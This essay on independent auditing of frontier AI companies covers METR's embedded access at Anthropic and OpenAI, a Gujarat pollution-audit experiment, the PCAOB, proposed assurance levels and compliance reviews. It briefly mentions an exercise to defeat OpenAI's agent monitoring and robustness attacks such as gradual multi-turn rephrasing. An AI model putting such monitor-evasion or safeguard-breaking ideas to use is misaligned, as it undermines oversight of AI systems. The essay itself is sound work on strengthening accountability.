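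Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but thought that if they were necessary to get the report, "then so be it". He also wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator could read the same files under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether it agrees, which would reveal nothing to competitors. METR could also publish a hash of the unredacted report, so that readers could check the full text against it if it comes out in a few years.

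### From pledges to terms

In September 2026, between the start of METR's investigation and its results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators with the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

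On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI took a similar approach. Since GPT-4, it has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. Their GPT-5 tests covered areas including deception, hacking, and the ability to work independently for long periods. In October 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded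 assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models.

The terms have varied a good deal, even between reviews that METR published within a few weeks of each other.

| Work | Who and how long | What they could examine | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
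| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | METR; covered one month at four companies | Internal models with their chain of thought, and non-public evidence | Approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed; no editorial control |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | Three METR contributors | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic | METR; about 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks | Internal data, about fifteen interviews, private risk report | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
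| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and free tokens. It used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data.

METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in its assessment. EconoTimes describes the right to redact more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with the broader right could remove most of a report's substance without a veto, although it can't stop METR from telling readers that it has done so.

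OpenAI's right to request delays could matter as much. A warning about a model is most useful before its release, and a delay of a few weeks could hold the warning back until afterward. The agreed scopes create another risk, because an important issue may fall outside all four assessors' subjects. OpenAI is best placed to notice such a gap because it agreed to every scope, but it has little reason to point it out.

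The first results also fell short of the pledge. Amodei said that embedded evaluators would verify whether a company followed its commitments. METR's list of publications up to early November includes reviews of risk reports, tests of models and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, but no report on whether Anthropic ran its declared tests or obtained the required approvals. METR's staff may be well placed to check this now that they have internal tools. For example, they could compare the list of completed test runs with the scores Anthropic published for one model.

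### Can METR hold Anthropic to account?

Gyges thinks not, because METR isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. He published his essay in September, before Anthropic announced the October arrangements and before METR reported its findings, so some of his predictions can be compared with what happened.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at the company under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but it still has them. Few people understand this work, and many of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the accountants' might leave almost nobody to do it.

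Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies for access. An evaluator that upsets a company may not be invited back, and it can't do this kind of assessment without access.

METR's record since then is better than Gyges's argument suggests. It had already called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it published a less reassuring reading of the threshold than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so they don't seem to have been looking for this result. However, the acceleration finding was not a severe test of METR's independence. News that a company's research is moving twice as fast may frighten the public, but it also appeals to prospective shareholders. Publishing a finding that Anthropic had skipped a test or misreported a score would be a better test of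 METR's independence, and METR has not yet done so.

The complaint about staff is harder to answer. Two and a half people can study one question well in eleven weeks, but they can't also follow every model a company trains, every incident and every release decision. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to hire, but it has to divide its staff between Anthropic, OpenAI and its other research.

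Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank can't send its supervisors home because it dislikes their conclusions, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore fits the working arrangements, such as desks and laptops, better than the legal powers. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR could embarrass it by telling the public, which gives METR some influence as long as Anthropic cares about its reputation for safety. The White House accord has no legal force either, so it doesn't change this.

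Giving outside reviewers more access also makes them more attractive to thieves. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. But an evaluator that holds the secrets of several competing developers could be a better target than any one of them, so a company has a legitimate reason to limit what leaves its offices.

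Commenting on the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Other researchers could repeat METR's analysis of the benchmark trend if they had the scores, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat a judgement that rests on redacted evidence and private interviews.

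## What makes an external audit trustworthy?

Readers of a redacted review have to rely on the reviewer, so it matters who chose and paid that reviewer and whether anyone checked the work. The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the truth.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years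 in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

The prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

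In 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within days. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" might happen but not when.
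- In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the research centre that helped run the experiment. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but 59% did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking too good.

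The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Auditors under the new system still weren't perfectly truthful. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, describes them as "more than three-quarters of the way there" in the MIT Energy Initiative's *New approach to emissions auditing*.

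Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. In a parallel experiment, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. More inspections alone may therefore achieve less than giving auditors a reason to be honest.

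### What carries over to AI?

AI developers also choose their own outside reviewers, so those reviewers have a similar reason to please them. Auditors in Gujarat were subject to credential and rotation requirements and still filed false reports, which is a reason not to rely on those safeguards.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The higher fee may have produced much of the effect by making a proper audit affordable. An AI regulator that copied only the random assignment might not get the same results.

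Back-checks are also easier for pollution than for AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days apart. AI has few agreed methods for measuring safety, and a second team would need access to the same model and logs. Back-checks would work best on plain facts, such as whether a run appears in the job log or whether two hashes match.

Suppose an auditor examines the invented developer's forty releases, and a second team repeats the work on eight of them, chosen at random. If the auditor has filed one false report, the second team has a 20% chance of checking that release. With five false reports, the chance of checking at least one is about 69%. Random back-checks therefore deter habitual dishonesty better than a single lie about an important model, so the most dangerous releases should all get a second check.

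Gujarat's regulator could also close plants or cut off their water and electricity, and almost 10% of plants had lost their utilities for some time in the year before the experiment. An honest report will change a company's behaviour less if nobody has the power to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues think their reforms matter less for Gujarat's largest plants, because large, mostly non-profit institutions audit those plants and may care more about their reputations. METR, a nonprofit that takes no payment for risk assessments, resembles these institutions more than a firm selling cheap audits. However, the researchers had no data on how accurate the large institutions' audits were.

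### Arthur Andersen and the PCAOB

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped to design, and it risked losing $52 million in fees if it upset Enron.

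Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. It also created the PCAOB, whose standards on controls and sampling appeared in earlier sections. The PCAOB inspects audit firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Before the Act, the profession relied largely on firms reviewing each other.

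Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. For years, several governments, including China's, did not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These measures are indirect because nobody knew the companies' true accounts, whereas the back-checkers in Gujarat knew the true pollution levels.

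Inspections haven't solved the problem, though. Brundage and colleagues note that the PCAOB has repeatedly found auditors paying too little attention to detail and following procedures mechanically. Companies still pay their own auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, much like a back-check. The PCAOB could draw on a century of accounting practice when it started, but an AI overseer would have to write many of its standards from scratch.

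### Four levels of assurance

An "external audit" of an AI company could mean three weeks of queries to one model or years of monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell the difference. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
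|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents about it | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of test logs; decision records; staff interviews | All models, including their weights; any system, process or decision | Tamper-evident logs across the company; hardware tests; unannounced inspections |
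| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks |
| Example of a conclusion | We found no evidence that this model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule for this model | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
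| Feasible | Now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Possibly late 2027, with investment |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can establish whether a developer ran its declared tests. At AAL-1, an auditor could send the invented developer's prompts to the model and get a score near 96%, but would have to take the company's word that it ran the test in March. An AAL-2 auditor would see samples of the logs and decision records. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor at this level to catch a company that reports only its favourable results, but not one that has long worked to conceal the unfavourable ones. If the safety team had hidden its four failed runs on an unlisted machine, an AAL-2 auditor would probably miss them.

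"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 came closer to AAL-2 in length and use of interviews, but that work examined the speed of research, not whether the company had followed its release rules.

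The two higher levels are hard to reach mainly because the auditor has to be confident that the company hasn't left out anything important. A small action, such as carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave little trace. Witnessed logs and hardware attestation would help, but they are not ready to cover a whole company.

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly find mistakes and carelessness, so stating the level would also correct the common belief that a clean audit rules out fraud. Audit conclusions can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse or go under review automatically after an important change. If the invented developer loosened the filter that blocks harmful requests, for example, its customers would learn that last month's conclusion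 no longer applied.

### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* how an outsider could check whether a company follows its safety framework. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. They describe three versions of a compliance review, with the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) as the basic reviewers.

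| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in the relevant risks |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also records of daily operations, system logs and test results |
| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
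| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company isn't complying | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review is cheap and exposes few secrets, so a company might reasonably start with it. But it would give the public almost no assurance, because a company that failed could still announce that it had been reviewed. Only the comprehensive review includes the logs and raw results that could reveal the hypothetical developer's unreported runs.

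The choice of criteria matters because broad promises are hard to test. Suppose a company promises that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe, will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning this promise into controls with yes-or-no answers, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case, whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether a meeting follows each release. Someone also has to read the safety case itself, because a company could hold every meeting and still leave an obvious error in it.

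The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, separates two kinds of outside assessment that companies often describe in similar terms. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or following its reasoning from results to decision. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards.

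To confirm the refusal test result, an auditor would run the same 1,000 prompts with the same scoring rule. A robustness assessor might instead rephrase the requests or build up to them over a long conversation. A model could score 96% on the original test and still fail badly under this pressure. The developer would then have reported accurately on a test that made the model look safer than it was. A model might also resist every attack even though the developer never ran its declared test. When a company announces that outsiders tested its model, this usually doesn't mean that anyone verified the company's claims.

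The Forum notes that replication needs a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, both of which are often hard to get. It also describes a third use of outsiders, helping the developer design or run its own tests. This can improve the tests, but outsiders who helped shouldn't later audit them, just as Andersen shouldn't have audited arrangements it had advised on. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, and its report generally leaves them to decide when outside assessment is appropriate.

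### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 cover

Customers who want to know whether an AI company is trustworthy often ask for a certificate instead of an audit of a particular model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body certifies a company after checking that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

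The company defines which parts of its business the certificate covers and sets many of its own objectives. The standard doesn't set a minimum refusal rate or a limit on dangerous capabilities. A certified company may have a sound process for planning safety tests and still report the best of five test runs for one model. The certification body might find this if it examined that release, but the certificate doesn't show whether it did.

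SOC 2 is an accountant's report, although companies often advertise it as a certificate. The accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

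A hospital could use a SOC 2 Type 2 report to judge whether a developer restricts access to patient data. The hospital would learn little about whether the model helps people make weapons, because SOC 2 doesn't require tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer could also ask its accountant to check whether both officers signed before each release, as the release rule requires, and the method would suit that check. But a company can get a SOC 2 report without doing this.

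Homewood and colleagues note that companies usually advertise such certifications but share the full reports only under confidentiality agreements. A customer should ask for the report and check which systems it covers and what exceptions the auditor found. Brundage and colleagues consider ordinary security audits mature, but checks on AI-specific problems, such as theft of model weights, far less developed.

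### Secrets, costs and too few auditors

Developers object that every outsider with access to their secrets could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count isn't limited to auditors, but the danger is real, and METR's two security incidents show that attackers are interested in evaluators.

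The usual remedies are tiered access and clean rooms, as for internal auditors. Banks and defence contractors already let private firms audit them under such conditions, which is fairly good evidence that the approach can work. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried running tests inside trusted hardware, which keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

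Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. If a company refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds evidence. A developer would then have less to gain by withholding a damaging log. Some refusals will be justified, so someone independent would have to settle disputes.

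Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws. The bigger burden may be on senior safety staff, who would have to answer questions instead of working on the next model. A company can reduce this burden by appointing one person to deal with the auditor and by fixing obvious gaps before the review starts. Audits would be harder for small developers, because some costs are the same whatever the company's size.

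In Gujarat, proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year, and Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant. They call both figures tentative and say they can't rule out that the reform brought no net benefit. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, where much of the benefit would come from preventing rare disasters.

The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time employees worldwide. Accounting firms have far more staff and know how to run an audit, but few of them understand frontier models. AI evaluators understand the models but have fewer staff and less audit experience. Homewood and colleagues suggest the two could work together, but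 warn that sharing the work may blur who is accountable for the result. To address this, Brundage and colleagues would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics for part-time audit work and creating an accreditation scheme with separate qualifications in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Consumer product testing shows that steady demand can create a large industry of competent laboratories, but this took decades. If lawmakers require more audits than qualified people can do, they will encourage quick and shallow ones. Accreditation would help customers avoid incompetent auditors, but it can't guarantee honesty, as Gujarat's certified auditors show.

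### Box-ticking

An audit can become a formality in which the company produces the expected documents and the auditor ticks them off. Vague frameworks make this more likely, so Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace optional wording with conditions. For example, a company that says it "may" consult outside experts could specify which test results would require it to.

A company can satisfy precise rules without achieving their purpose. If the auditor checks only that every release has a refusal score above 95%, the safety team has a reason to make the test easier. This is another reason to let auditors set some of the metrics. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors widen the investigation when something looks odd, and point to penetration testing, in which a company pays security experts to attack its systems. These experts can find serious weaknesses that good in-house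 teams and checklists have missed.

This argument is persuasive for security, where a successful break-in proves that a weakness exists. An auditor who suspects that a team hid a failed run has no test as clear as that and must rely more on judgement. Giving auditors more freedom also makes their conclusions harder to compare and makes it easier for a company to choose a sympathetic auditor. A sensible compromise would be a fixed set of checks for every audit, including a complete list of releases and a search for unreported runs, plus time to follow up anything suspicious.

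Interviews can also become a formality, because employees may fear retaliation or own shares that would lose value if the review went badly. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, and a clear explanation of what staff may lawfully tell the reviewer. The engineer who knows about the four missing runs is much more likely to mention them if no manager is in the room.

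### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Many proposed safeguards still let the developer hire its own auditor, including cooling-off periods, public lists of financial interests, and limits on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. In other fields, that limit is typically 10% or 15%, which AI auditors would struggle to meet because there are so few frontier developers. Many AI experts also own shares in these developers, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit but let other team members disclose theirs instead.

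These rules are worth having, but Gujarat also had rules about who could audit and for how long. Its auditors became much more honest only when the researchers changed who chose and paid them and whether anyone repeated their measurements. METR refuses payment, which addresses one of these points, but it still needs the developer's permission to enter, and no independent team routinely repeats its work.

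Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. But some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has little reason to pay for investigating it. A levy on developers, paid into a pool that a regulator or independent body controls, would be closer to the system in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. They don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well each one works, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

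Random assignment would need some changes for AI. A regulator could approve six audit teams, remove any with ties to a given developer, and choose among the rest at random. Another of the remaining teams could then repeat part of the audit. Because so few people are qualified, there might sometimes be only one eligible team left, and the developer could fairly object if that team had poor security.

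Under Illinois's law, developers will still hire their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. Illinois has until the first audits in 2028 to change this incentive, and it could start with back-checks, which would still let developers choose their auditors.
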